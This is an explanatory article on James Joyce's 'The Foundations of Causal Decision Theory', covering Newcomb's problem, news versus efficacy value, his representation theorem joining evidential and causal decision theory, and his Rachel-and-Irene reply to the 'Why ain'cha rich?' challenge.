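# James Joyce's The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory and His Defense of Two-Boxing

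## Newcomb's problem and the two rules for valuing an act

According to causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent should choose the act that, as far as the agent can tell, will do the most to bring about good outcomes. According to its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent should choose the act whose performance would be the best news, whether or not the act causes the good outcomes it indicates. The two theories recommend the same act in nearly every everyday choice, but they differ in a family of cases called Newcomb problems, named after a puzzle about two boxes of money.

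James M. Joyce is a professor of philosophy at the University of Michigan who works on epistemology, decision theory and the philosophy of science. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), he sided with causal decision theory (CDT) on Newcomb problems and tried to fix what he saw as its great weakness, that it lacked a mathematical foundation as good as that of evidential decision theory (EDT). His solution was a single theorem that serves both theories. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected Joyce a member in 2024, and its profile *James Michael Joyce* credits the book with resolving doubts about CDT through this theorem.

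### The two boxes

An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this and knows that nothing anyone does now will change the contents.

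| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing whether the opaque box is full or empty. But the box is usually empty for people who two-box and full for people who one-box.

Comparing the theories on this case requires the agent's credences, which are degrees of belief measured as probabilities. Suppose the predictor is right nine times in ten, and the agent, who has not yet decided, thinks the two choices equally likely. Each cell below is the agent's credence that the act and the state of the box will both match its row and column.

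| | Full | Empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Two-box | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

### News value and efficacy value

EDT and CDT both start from a set of states, which are ways the world might be that, together with the act, affect the outcome. In both, each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how much the agent wants it. An act's value is its expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with more weight on the more likely ones.

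The weights must depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he should not study, because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. He overlooks the fact that studying makes passing more likely. The theories differ in how they set the weights for each act.

In EDT they are ordinary conditional probabilities. The credence in a state S given an act A is P(S/A) = P(A & S)/P(A), and the *news value* of the act is

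V(A) = Σₛ P(S/A) × u(O[A, S]),

where O[A, S] is the outcome of doing A when S holds, u is its utility, and the sum runs over all the states. Joyce names this formula Jeffrey's Equation, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In the table, the credence that the box is full given one-boxing is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9, and given two-boxing it is 0.05/0.50, or 0.1. If dollars stand in for utility,

V(one-box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

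V(two-box) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

In *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, Brad Armendt (1986) reached the same figures for a predictor with the same record. EDT is the rule to choose the act with the highest news value, so a follower of EDT takes one box. If the predictor is right with probability r about both one-boxers and two-boxers, one-boxing has the higher news value whenever r is above 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly better than a coin toss.

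CDT has a different weight in the same place. Joyce writes it P(S\A), with the stroke leaning the other way, and it captures how far the agent believes that A would causally promote S. The *efficacy value* of an act is

U(A) = Σₛ P(S\A) × u(O[A, S]),

which Joyce calls Stalnaker's Equation, after Robert Stalnaker. CDT is the rule to choose the act with the highest efficacy value. Since the money is already in the opaque box or already absent, neither act promotes either state, and the weight on a full box is simply the agent's overall credence that it is full: 0.5, from the bottom row of the table, whichever act is under consideration.

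U(one-box) = 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000

U(two-box) = 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

The ranking doesn't depend on the even split, because two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever probability the agent gives to the box being full. An agent who is 90 percent sure it is full calculates $900,000 for one-boxing and $901,000 for two-boxing, and one who is 90 percent sure it is empty calculates $100,000 and $101,000.

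For the student with the exam, by contrast, V and U agree. Studying is evidence of passing because it helps cause the student to pass. According to Joyce, the two theories rarely conflict because most acts, like studying, indicate good results by producing them.

### The patsy gene

Joyce opens the book with a joke in which the reader is the agent. In the joke, decision theorists are notorious suckers because of a "patsy gene", which causes both an interest in decision theory and a lifetime of bad choices. Half of the people with the interest have the gene. A history of poor decisions is a sure sign of it, and about 49 percent of decision theorists have such a history. A reader who has chosen sensibly so far can therefore put the odds at 50 to 1 against having the gene. The remaining risk is that they have a late-onset form.

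He then offers a test for the gene. Everyone who reads as far as page 3 of the book has it, and everyone who stops before that lacks it. Reading on is harmless and even mildly enjoyable, if only for the fun of catching the fallacies. The reader is now on page 2. He opens page 3 by congratulating the reader on a wise choice, then offers condolences on the miserable life that the choice reveals.

Joyce calls stopping at page 2 the *auspicious* act because it is a sign that the reader lacks the gene, though it does nothing to bring that about. He calls turning the page the *efficacious* act because it causes the small pleasure and leaves the reader's genes unchanged. Let e be the value of the fun, G the much larger harm the gene does to its carrier, and q the reader's credence in having the gene. Because the test is infallible, stopping has a news value of 0 and turning the page has a news value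 of e − G, so stopping has the higher news value. The efficacy values are −qG for stopping and e − qG for turning, so turning is better by e on this measure. Joyce thinks it clearly irrational to give up the pleasure merely to have evidence that one is not a born sucker, "since one gains nothing at all by doing it".

In several older examples, a common cause links the act to the bad state, and there is no predictor. In one that Armendt attributes to Fisher, a smoker believes that a single genetic factor disposes people both to smoke and to get cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. Armendt gives the cigarette a utility of 2 and cancer a utility of −1,000, and sets the smoker's credence in cancer at 0.74 given smoking and 0.26 given abstaining. The news value of smoking is then about −738 and that of abstaining about −260, so EDT recommends abstaining, even though the smoker believes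 this does nothing to prevent cancer. In another example, two prisoners who cannot communicate, and who know that they think alike, must each decide whether to cooperate. Each prisoner's cooperation is good evidence that the other will cooperate too, but has no effect on what the other does. These cases are the usual reply to the objection that Newcomb's problem is too fanciful to matter, since correlations of this kind do occur.

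### From Nozick to Lewis

Jeffrey published his theory in 1965. In 1969 Robert Nozick presented Newcomb's problem, which he credited to the physicist William Newcomb, as a conflict between Jeffrey's kind of expected utility and dominance, the principle that an act which is better in every state is better overall. Stalnaker came across the problem in 1972 and proposed a solution in a letter, published in 1980 as *Letter to David Lewis*. He weighted each outcome by the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do A, S would be the case", instead of by P(S/A). Only "an ostrich", he wrote, would count an act's being evidence for something desirable as a reason to do it. Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked out the proposal in 1978 and distinguished V from U. Brian Skyrms in 1980 and David Lewis in 1981 did without the probabilities of conditionals. Skyrms averaged an act's value over hypotheses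 about the factors beyond the agent's influence, and Lewis over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend on what the agent does. In *Causal decision theory* (reprinted in 1988), Lewis called Jeffrey's approach simple, elegant and powerful but "not quite right", because it commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". In *Preface to this edition* (2016), written for a reissue of Ellery Eells's *Rational Decision and Causality*, Skyrms recalled that the causal versions soon turned out to be one theory, given some auxiliary assumptions, and that Jeffrey himself thought CDT gave the right answer.

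The auxiliary assumptions concern how much is settled about what would happen if the agent acted, and J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) sorts versions of causal decision theory by them in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper assumed that for every available act there is a definite outcome that would follow. Gallow illustrates the problem with this assumption using a bet on a coin toss that costs $100 and pays back at most $1. If there is no fact about how the coin would land if the agent took the bet, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false. Each gets a probability of zero, so the bet gets a value of zero, as if it were harmless. Lewis and Skyrms avoided this problem by assuming only a definite chance for each outcome. Joyce, like the philosopher Howard Sobel, allowed that even the chances might be indefinite, and defined P(S\A)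 by imaging, which shifts credence from possibilities where the agent does not do A to similar ones where the agent does. His reading of the result is still close to Stalnaker's. He wrote that to evaluate an act is "to ask what would happen were it to be done". These differences do not affect Newcomb's problem, because the contents of the boxes are definite and the same whatever the agent does.

### The missing theorem

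By the 1990s, causal theorists had several formulas and broadly agreed on how to use them. But Joyce judged causal decision theory "something of a mess" theoretically, because it had no adequate representation theorem.

Such a theorem lays down axioms for an agent's preferences. One typical axiom is transitivity, which requires an agent who prefers a to b and b to c to prefer a to c. The theorem establishes that, for any agent who obeys the axioms, there are a probability function and a utility function whose expected utilities rank the options as the agent does. In Armendt's strong version, the preferences also determine the probabilities exactly, and the utilities up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature scales.

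Joyce held that no decision theory deserves to be taken seriously without a representation theorem, for two reasons. Such a theorem ensures that the theory's notion of expected utility makes sense and that it applies across a wide range of decisions. The credence table illustrates the first reason. Nobody finds the number 0.45 by looking inward, or feels a desire of exactly 2 for a cigarette and −1,000 for cancer. If orderly preferences guarantee that such numbers exist, a theorist may use them to describe the agent. Without that guarantee, an instruction to maximize U might refer to nothing. The second reason matters because a formula that works for tidy examples about boxes may have no clear application to an agent with many options and untidy beliefs. A theorem with general axioms can show that the formula still applies.

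Joyce admired Ethan Bolker's representation theorem for EDT enough to make it the standard for all others, though he thought it put too few constraints on belief. Many had assumed that some adaptation of the theory in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* could serve as a basis for CDT, but Joyce spends a chapter arguing that Savage's theory is not an acceptable basis. In 1986 Armendt had proved a representation theorem for Skyrms's version of CDT by adapting a result by Fishburn, with the express aim of putting the theory on an equal footing with its competitors. Joyce reviewed the existing results and found none of them fully acceptable. He traced part of the trouble to the causal formulas themselves, which apply only when one describes the decision in a very specific and detailed way.

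Joyce summed up the predicament as a choice between "an ill-founded theory with true consequences" and a well-founded one whose consequences are sometimes false. This description assumes that two-boxing is right. Joyce reported a broad consensus, "albeit not universal", that CDT is right where the theories disagree, but Terry Horgan, Paul Horwich, and Caspar Hare with Brian Hedden have argued for one-boxing. To a convinced one-boxer there is no predicament, because EDT has both the better theorem and the better answer. A better theorem for CDT could not change that person's mind about the boxes. It could only remove EDT's formal advantage, leaving the two sides to argue about which act is rational.

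## Probability under a supposition and the theorem that joins the two rules

The causal formulas that Joyce inherited give the right answer only if the agent divides the possibilities into the right states. In Newcomb's problem, the obvious division is between a full and an empty box. An agent could equally well divide the possibilities by whether the prediction is correct. In the credence table, the agent is 0.9 confident that it is, and each act has a definite payoff either way.

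| | Prediction correct (0.9) | Prediction wrong (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Skyrms's formula weights each state by the agent's unconditional credence in it. Although the formula was designed for CDT, with these states it gives the same values as EDT: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 for one-boxing and 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000 for two-boxing.

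The error arises because the agent has some influence over whether the prediction is correct. If the box is full, one-boxing makes the prediction correct and two-boxing makes it wrong. Unconditional credences are the right weights only for states that the act does not influence, so the agent has to find such states before using the formula. Joyce calls this problem partition dependence and finds it in every earlier version of CDT.

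Lewis and Sobel were willing to let an act's computed value depend on how the possibilities are divided. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, argued that a theory of choice for real people cannot allow this, because people seldom describe their options finely enough to settle everything they care about. He required partition invariance, meaning that an act's computed value stays the same however one divides the possibilities. Jeffrey's Equation already has this property. It gives $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, whether the states concern the contents of the box or the success of the prediction. Joyce planned to keep this property and change the probabilities used in the equation.

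### Two ways of supposing

The change depends on the idea of supposing something to be true. A supposition function, written P(X‖C), gives the credence in X on the supposition that C. Joyce sets three conditions on it:

- Coherence: for each C, the values P(X‖C) obey the laws of probability.
- Certainty: P(C‖C) = 1.
- Regularity: P(X‖C) is at least as great as P(C & X), so supposing C never takes probability away from possibilities in which C already holds.

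Conditioning and imaging both meet these conditions. To condition on one-boxing, the agent discards the two-boxing row of the credence table and scales up the remaining credences, so 0.45 for full and 0.05 for empty become 0.9 and 0.1.

To image on one-boxing, the agent moves the probability of each two-boxing possibility to the one-boxing possibility most like it, which is the one with the same contents in the opaque box. So 0.05 moves to "one-box, full" and 0.45 to "one-box, empty". The totals are 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5 for full and 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5 for empty, the same as the agent's credences before supposing anything.

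Conditioning, unlike imaging, preserves the nine-to-one ratio between the two one-boxing possibilities. Joyce points out that conditioning is the only supposition function that always preserves such ratios.

Joyce connects the two procedures with the indicative and subjunctive moods. In indicative supposition, a person provisionally adds a proposition to what they know. In subjunctive supposition, they imagine a situation where the proposition is true but things are otherwise as close as possible to how they actually are. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2024), illustrates the contrast with a watch. Learning that I own a Rolex gives me evidence that I am rich, but bringing it about that I own one makes me poorer.

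Imaging gives the causal answer only with a suitable standard of similarity. If the most similar possibility were the one in which the predictor does equally well, the 0.45 on "two-box, empty", a correct prediction, would move to "one-box, full". Imaging would then give a full box a probability of 0.9, just as conditioning does. CDT needs a standard that holds fixed whatever the act does not influence. The three conditions do not supply this standard, so it has to come from the agent's causal beliefs.

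With that standard in place, the awkward partition does no harm. On the supposition of one-boxing, the prediction is correct if the box is full, which has a probability of 0.5. On the supposition of two-boxing, it is correct if the box is empty, which also has a probability of 0.5. Hence

U(one-box) = 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000

U(two-box) = 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,001,000 = $501,000,

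which are the values that CDT gave with the original states.

### States that leave the payoff open

Some partitions do not determine how much money each act yields. Suppose the agent asks only whether they will leave with at least $1,000. A two-boxer certainly will, but could have either $1,000 or $1,001,000, so the agent needs a value for "two-box and leave with at least $1,000" to apply the formula.

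Joyce shows how to find it. For an act A and a coarse state E, one averages the utilities of the fully detailed possibilities ω, using probabilities that are already imaged on A:

U(A & E) = Σ_ω [P(ω & E\A) / P(E\A)] × u(ω).

For two-boxing this is 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000. E is certain on the supposition that you two-box, so $501,000 is also the value of the act. On the supposition that you one-box, E has a probability of 0.5, and you get $1,000,000 if E is true and nothing otherwise, so the value of one-boxing is $500,000.

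The agent must use imaged probabilities inside the state as well as between states. If she used ordinary conditional credences to calculate the two-boxer's expected payoff, she would get 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000, and would take one box.

### The general equation

Joyce's formula for a coarse state is Jeffrey's Equation with imaged probabilities in place of ordinary ones. In the book Joyce generalizes it to any supposition function:

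V(X‖A) = Σₛ [P(S & X‖A) / P(X‖A)] × u(O[A, S]).

This is the value of X on the supposition that the agent does A. The rule of choice is to pick an act A for which V(A‖A) is highest, that is, to value each act on the supposition that one performs it. When X is A itself, the denominator is 1 by the certainty condition and the equation shrinks to

V(A‖A) = Σₛ P(S‖A) × u(O[A, S]).

If supposing is conditioning, this is Jeffrey's Equation and the rule is EDT. If supposing is imaging, it is Stalnaker's Equation and the rule is CDT.

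Joyce argues that any reasonable theory of conditional utility must have this form, because it must be partition invariant and only equations of this form are. He concludes that "all value is news value", seen from some epistemic perspective. On his view, a causal theorist who values two-boxing at $501,000 is, like an evidential theorist, asking how welcome a piece of news would be. But the causal theorist first imagines performing the act with the contents of the box unchanged, while the evidential theorist first imagines learning that they perform it.

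The word "news" is a little strained here. It was a natural term for Jeffrey's quantity because there the agent evaluates an act as something they have found out, but an agent who images on two-boxing does not treat it that way. The equation establishes that the two theories average utilities in the same way. A causal theorist can accept this without thinking that the point of acting is to receive good news.

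### Bolker's theorem and the missing beliefs

The equation still needed a representation theorem. Bolker's theorem concerns an agent who ranks propositions by how much they would like to learn that each is true. If the ranking satisfies Bolker's axioms, at least one pair of probability and utility functions satisfies Jeffrey's Equation and ranks the propositions as the agent does. Usually many pairs do.

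Take a farmer who cares only about whether the harvest succeeds. All three of these descriptions fit the same preferences:

| | Credence in success | Credence in failure | Utility of success | Utility of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | −1 |
| Second | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 | −3 |
| Third | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 | −1/3 |

On all three descriptions, success is the best news, failure is the worst, and "the harvest will succeed or fail", which is no news, has a value of 0. Intermediate propositions also keep the same order. If half of the probability of success belongs to an early harvest, "failure or an early success" has a value of −1/3 on the first description, −0.6 on the second and −1/7 on the third, always between failure and no news. A farmer who is more confident of success but dreads failure more ranks these propositions in the same order as one who is less confident and less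 fearful.

The general rule, which Bolker proved, is that if P and u fit a ranking, with u set at 0 for a proposition that is certainly true, then so do

P_c(X) = P(X) × (1 + c·u(X)) and u_c(X) = u(X) × (1 + c) / (1 + c·u(X))

for any number c that keeps 1 + c·u(X) safely above zero. The second row of the table comes from the first with c = 1/2, and the third with c = −1/2. The freedom disappears only if the agent's utilities have no upper or lower bound, and Joyce thinks that rational preferences should be bounded.

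The farmer's preferences therefore don't determine even whether success is more likely than failure. Joyce saw the further problem that an agent whose preferences don't settle such comparisons could satisfy all of Bolker's axioms and still hold beliefs that no probability function fits, for instance that X is more likely than Y and not-X is more likely than not-Y.

Joyce repairs this by adding axioms for belief. He supplements the agent's preference ranking with a confidence ranking, which orders propositions by how likely the agent finds them. This ranking must obey conditions due to Bruno de Finetti. For example, it must be transitive, and if A and B are each incompatible with C, it must rank "A or C" above "B or C" exactly when it ranks A above B. Joyce also adds a continuity condition from the mathematician Villegas and two conditions that connect belief to preference.

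One of the tying conditions applies when Z is very good news, X and Y are both worse, and X is at least as good as Y. If "X or Z" is worse news than "Y or Z", then X must be more probable than Y, because it lowers the average more, and the agent's confidence ranking must also place X above Y. Given all these conditions, exactly one probability function fits both rankings, and the utilities are fixed once one chooses a zero and a unit. In the farmer's case, a single credence is enough to determine which row is correct. If the farmer's credence in success is 3/4, then c = (3/4 − 1/2)/(1/2 × 1) = 1/2, and only the second row is left.

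### Why not derive belief from preference?

Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage had hoped to avoid separate axioms for belief by showing that anyone with rational preferences must have beliefs that obey the laws of probability. Within Bolker's framework, this would require that rational agents hold only the opinions that follow from their preferences.

Joyce rejects that requirement because it would make what people can believe depend on how strongly they desire things. Under it, the farmer could have no view about whether success is likelier than failure, but might acquire one by caring about the harvest without limit. Joyce's counterexample is a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire but can still think some events unlikely and treat some facts as evidence for others. He credits the underlying point to Isaac Levi, by way of Jeffrey.

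Other theories derive unique probabilities from preferences alone. Joyce calls their method "mostly smoke and mirrors" because it requires an implausibly rich supply of options. For any two events X and Y, there must be prospects A and B such that A's outcome if X happens is exactly as desirable as B's if Y happens, and A's outcome if X doesn't happen is exactly as desirable as B's if Y doesn't. Such prospects may not exist when one event is wonderful and the other dreadful.

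Joyce's approach also has a drawback, because his theorem assumes that beliefs should obey the laws of probability, while Ramsey and Savage meant to explain why they should. He accepts this openly, since he holds that the laws of probability are a requirement of rationality in their own right. He also idealizes the agent, whose confidence ranking must at least be extendible to one that compares every pair of propositions and lets any proposition with nonzero probability be split into less probable ones.

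### The theorem of 1999

The book's main theorem extends this approach to suppositions. Chapter 7 of Joyce (1999), *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, takes probability under a supposition and preference under a supposition as basic. The agent has opinions about what is likely if they do A and about what they would welcome if they do A. If these opinions satisfy the theorem's axioms, the general equation represents them. The agent's beliefs and preferences under each supposition then have the structure that Jeffrey's theory requires of beliefs and preferences in general.

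The theorem does not specify the kind of supposition. With indicative supposition it provides a foundation for EDT, and with subjunctive supposition it provides one for CDT, though Joyce added that it serves both theories only "with proper qualifications". He considered it the most widely applicable and intuitively satisfying result of its kind so far.

Joyce's theorem differs from Armendt's 1986 theorem in its assumptions. Both use preferences under hypotheses. In one of Armendt's examples, a person likes the idea of swimming this afternoon less under the hypothesis that it rains. But Armendt derived the agent's probabilities from preferences, and to do so he assumed that the agent also ranks lotteries at stated odds over all sorts of propositions, such as a 3-to-1 lottery between the news that the Cubs win the pennant and the news that the White Sox do. He also assumed that, for any two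 incompatible hypotheses, there is something the agent would like better under the first and something else they would like better under the second. He called this "a fairly strong structural condition" and suggested treating the whole apparatus as an ideal ranking into which real preferences should fit. Joyce lists the theorem by Peter Fishburn that Armendt adapted among the results that obtain uniqueness through implausible assumptions.

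Armendt's derivation of Skyrms's formula also requires a suitable partition, and he offers a test for one. A state K is suitable if, once the agent assumes K, also assuming that they do A doesn't change how much they favor A. "The box is full" passes this test, but "the prediction is correct" fails because adding "and I take one box" implies that the box is full. The test is useful for finding suitable states, but Joyce's equation removes the need to look for them.

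The theorem's reception was favorable, at least on technical grounds. A notice of Joyce's book in the *Philosophical Review* (2001) called it a significant contribution to both causal and noncausal decision theory. Two other reviewers had reasons to resist the framework. Levi, who reviewed the book in 2000, denies that deliberating agents can have credences about their own choices, an assumption the framework makes throughout. Richard Bradley, who reviewed it in *Economics and Philosophy* (2001), had published a rival theorem in 1999 that uses preferences about conditionals. Joyce objected that Bradley's theorem requires, for any propositions X and Y, some Z that makes "Y and Z" exactly as desirable as X, so that however bad Y is, some Z must exactly make up the difference.

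The theorem applies to both theories, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. It also takes beliefs under subjunctive supposition as given. Jeffrey hoped to analyze causal beliefs in terms of ordinary conditional probabilities, and the theorem does not show that imaging is indispensable. Joyce argues for that separately in the book's fifth chapter.

### Bets on the laws of nature

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, challenges the general equation itself. He credits Joyce with unifying the two theories but argues, building on examples by Arif Ahmed, that no theory of the unified form can give a causal theorist everything they want.

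Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold, and suppose the agent is more than 50 percent confident of D. In the first problem, the agent affirms D by raising a hand or denies D by keeping the hand down. The agent cares only about being right, so raising the hand seems the obvious choice.

In the second problem, let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent raises the hand now. The agent gains a large prize M if H is true and a small prize T for not raising the hand. Since nobody can now influence the state of the world in 1900, this looks like Newcomb's problem, with the truth of H corresponding to the full box. A causal theorist should leave the hand down and collect T.

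If D is true, then H is true exactly when the agent raises the hand. This rules out two combinations, and the remaining probabilities under each supposition can be any numbers that add up to 1:

| Supposing that the agent | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raises the hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| does not | 0 | d | e | f |

In the first problem, raising the hand is better only if D is more probable on the supposition of raising it than not-D is on the supposition of not raising it, so a > d + f. In the second, leaving the hand down is better for every size of prize only if raising the hand does not make H more probable, so a + b ≤ d. But then a ≤ d ≤ d + f, which contradicts the first requirement.

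Elga's proof does not use the regularity condition, so it covers all of Joyce's supposition functions and more. It leaves the 1999 theorem intact as mathematics but threatens Joyce's claim that every tenable theory of choice has the form of the general equation, at least if both verdicts are right. EDT avoids this problem by rejecting the second verdict. In a 2016 review of Ahmed's book, Joyce denied that a closely related bet on the past is a genuine Newcomb problem. As Fusco summarizes his reasoning, if D is true, then one of the agent's apparent options is impossible, though the agent does not know which, so only the cases where D is false should count.

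Fusco defends both verdicts. In CDT an act's value can depend on how likely the agent thinks they are to perform it, and that credence can change during deliberation. The two problems offer different prizes, so an agent who begins both with the same credences may become confident of raising the hand in the first and of not raising it in the second. Elga's proof shows that the two verdicts can't both hold for a single credence function, but Fusco argues that by the time of action the agent has a different credence function in each problem. If the agent faces both problems at once, the prizes add up. Leaving the hand down then still dominates only if T is larger than the stake on D, so CDT does not always require it.

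This reply seems to need a further step. If the agent in the first problem holds the past fixed when supposing an act, H is equally probable under either act. Then a + b = d, and denying D is at least as good as affirming it, whatever the agent's credences are and however deliberation has changed them. The first verdict can hold only if the agent lets the past vary in that problem. But Fusco's own constraint on imaging holds fixed any state that the agent is certain they cannot influence, and the agent is certain that they can influence neither H nor D. Elga proves that no supposition function can hold both fixed when the credence in D is above one half.

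One way out is to suppose an act while holding the laws fixed when betting on the laws and the past fixed when betting on the past. Elga considers this but notes that nobody has a general rule for which to hold fixed, especially in a choice that mixes the two. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* instead proposes that agents should follow EDT on the assumption that facts beyond their influence determine the act, follow CDT on the assumption that those facts do not, and weight the two results by their credences in those assumptions.

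## The case for taking both boxes and the challenge "Why ain'cha rich?"

Joyce's theorem serves EDT as well as CDT, so the case for two-boxing has to rest on an argument about the boxes themselves. The usual one is the dominance argument:

1. The opaque box already holds $1,000,000 or nothing.
2. The agent's choice has no influence on which it holds.
3. Whether the box is full or empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing.
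4. An agent should judge acts by what they bring about.
5. Therefore the agent should take both boxes.

Comparing payoffs state by state is not enough to justify taking both boxes. The student who thought studying was pointless made the same kind of comparison, and he went wrong because studying influences whether he passes. The argument for taking both boxes avoids his mistake by including the premise that the choice does not influence what is in the box.

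A follower of EDT can accept all of this and still deny that agents should judge acts by what they bring about. Joyce has held since the book that they should. He restated the principle in a 2009 talk, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (2012), he added that rationality demands nothing more, provided the agent's beliefs accurately reflect the evidence about what the acts are likely to cause.

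Spencer and Wells defend two-boxing without relying on dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, they offer counterexamples to the causal dominance principle and argue from a different principle, which links rational choice to guidance and to maximizing actual value.

The claim that the choice has no influence can also fail, depending on how the predictor works. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) argues that a predictor accurate enough to make EDT and CDT disagree could exist today, using ordinary statistical patterns in people's choices, and that two-boxing is right in such a case. But Neal thinks near-perfect accuracy would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. If the simulation would be conscious, a person making the choice cannot tell whether she is the participant or the simulation. Because her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave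 it empty if she is the simulation, Neal concludes that CDT itself favors one-boxing in this case. He concedes that some will say this breaks the rules of the problem. His exception does not apply to Joyce's version, in which the predictor is a psychologist who judges what type of person someone is.

### The challenge

One-boxers reply that they end up with more money. Their taunt, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", gives the argument its name. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, call it the best-known argument for EDT. With a predictor who is right nine times in ten, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $101,000. Anyone who understands the problem can foresee this, and the agent wants only money, so one-boxers conclude that taking one box is the rational choice.

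These averages are the news values of the two acts. Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that assuming a rational act is one with the highest average return would therefore be circular, because that is what EDT says. He thinks the challenge works better as an inference to the best explanation. Followers of EDT get richer than followers of CDT, supposedly because EDT gives rational advice and CDT does not.

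*Newcomb University*, a one-act play by Elga (2019), shows the challenge's intuitive force. Professor Causey keeps putting his finger into electrical outlets and getting shocked. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will touch it. If it predicts a touch, it shocks them if they touch it and gives them a worse shock if they don't. If it predicts no touch, it plays a pleasant melody if they touch it and does nothing otherwise. Causey is better off touching the outlet in either case, yet only people who reason as he does ever get shocked.

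In the next scene, Professor Evidentia prepares to shock a visitor with a stun gun because doing so would be evidence that the visitor did not receive twenty shocks the week before. She covers her ears when the visitor tries to tell her what happened. Causey and Evidentia both look foolish, but Elga argues that their situations have essentially the same structure, so at least one of these impressions must be mistaken. A defender of either theory has to explain why the intuition against it is so tempting.

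### Rachel and Irene

Joyce answers the challenge through an exchange between Rachel, who two-boxes, and Irene, who one-boxes. In his version of the problem, each can take or refuse $1,000, and the psychologist has already put $1,000,000 into the bank account of anyone he expects to refuse. Rachel takes the $1,000 and gets nothing more, while Irene refuses it and gets the $1,000,000.

When Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich, Rachel replies that she is not the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse the $1,000. The two women had different opportunities, since Irene was choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while Rachel was choosing between nothing and $1,000.

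It follows that Rachel could not have received the million by choosing otherwise. As she tells Irene, the $1,000 was the most she could have received. If she had refused it, she would have received nothing.

Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Joyce thinks Rachel can and should say yes, even as a committed causal theorist, since being that type would have made her rich. Irene takes this as an admission that taking the money was a mistake. Joyce answers that Rachel is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". She can wish to be a refuser and still think that people of either type should take the $1,000.

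Wells supports the point about opportunities with a case he calls Bluecomb. An observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually gets $1,000,000, while Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue is richer, but he doesn't choose well, since he leaves $1,000 behind each time. Wells suggests that a predictor who relies on a brain scan does much the same thing as the observer, using a neural property instead of eye color.

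The comparison is imperfect. As Wells notes, EDT also favors two-boxing in Bluecomb, because agents who know their eye color learn nothing about the box from their choice. Bluecomb therefore shows that the agents who end up richer are not always the ones who chose better, but a one-boxer can accept that and deny that it happens in Newcomb's problem.

### Lewis's standoff

Lewis anticipated Joyce's reply in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He wrote that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million", because the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational. He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, so that nobody would think the irrational choice causes the reward.

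Lewis then asked whether one-boxers must agree that a predictor can reward irrationality in this way. He concluded, with regret, that they need not. Let M be the proposition that the million is in the box. One-boxing has the higher news value exactly when

P(M/one-box) > P(M/two-box) + 0.001,

where 0.001 is the visible $1,000 as a fraction of the million. Now imagine a reliable predictor who announces that she will leave the million only for people she expects to make whichever choice EDT counts as irrational. If that choice is one-boxing, then P(M/one-box) is close to 1 and P(M/two-box) is close to 0, so one-boxing has the higher news value and is rational by EDT after all. The same contradiction arises if the choice is two-boxing. If the two choices are tied, she never leaves the million, and then two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 and there is no tie. Such a predictor is impossible.

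A causal theorist can be sure, while choosing, that the predictor has rewarded the irrational choice, but an evidential theorist never can. Each side can consistently keep its view, and Lewis called the result a standoff. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, makes a similar complaint about the standard causalist reply, which he finds in both Lewis and Joyce. He argues that the reply shows CDT is consistent but gives an evidential theorist no reason to stop caring about the riches.

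One advantage of Joyce's version is that Rachel can explain the difference in wealth without calling Irene irrational. Irene already agrees that the psychologist settled the contents of both accounts beforehand and that refusing the $1,000 added nothing to her own. She can only deny that these facts affect which choice is rational.

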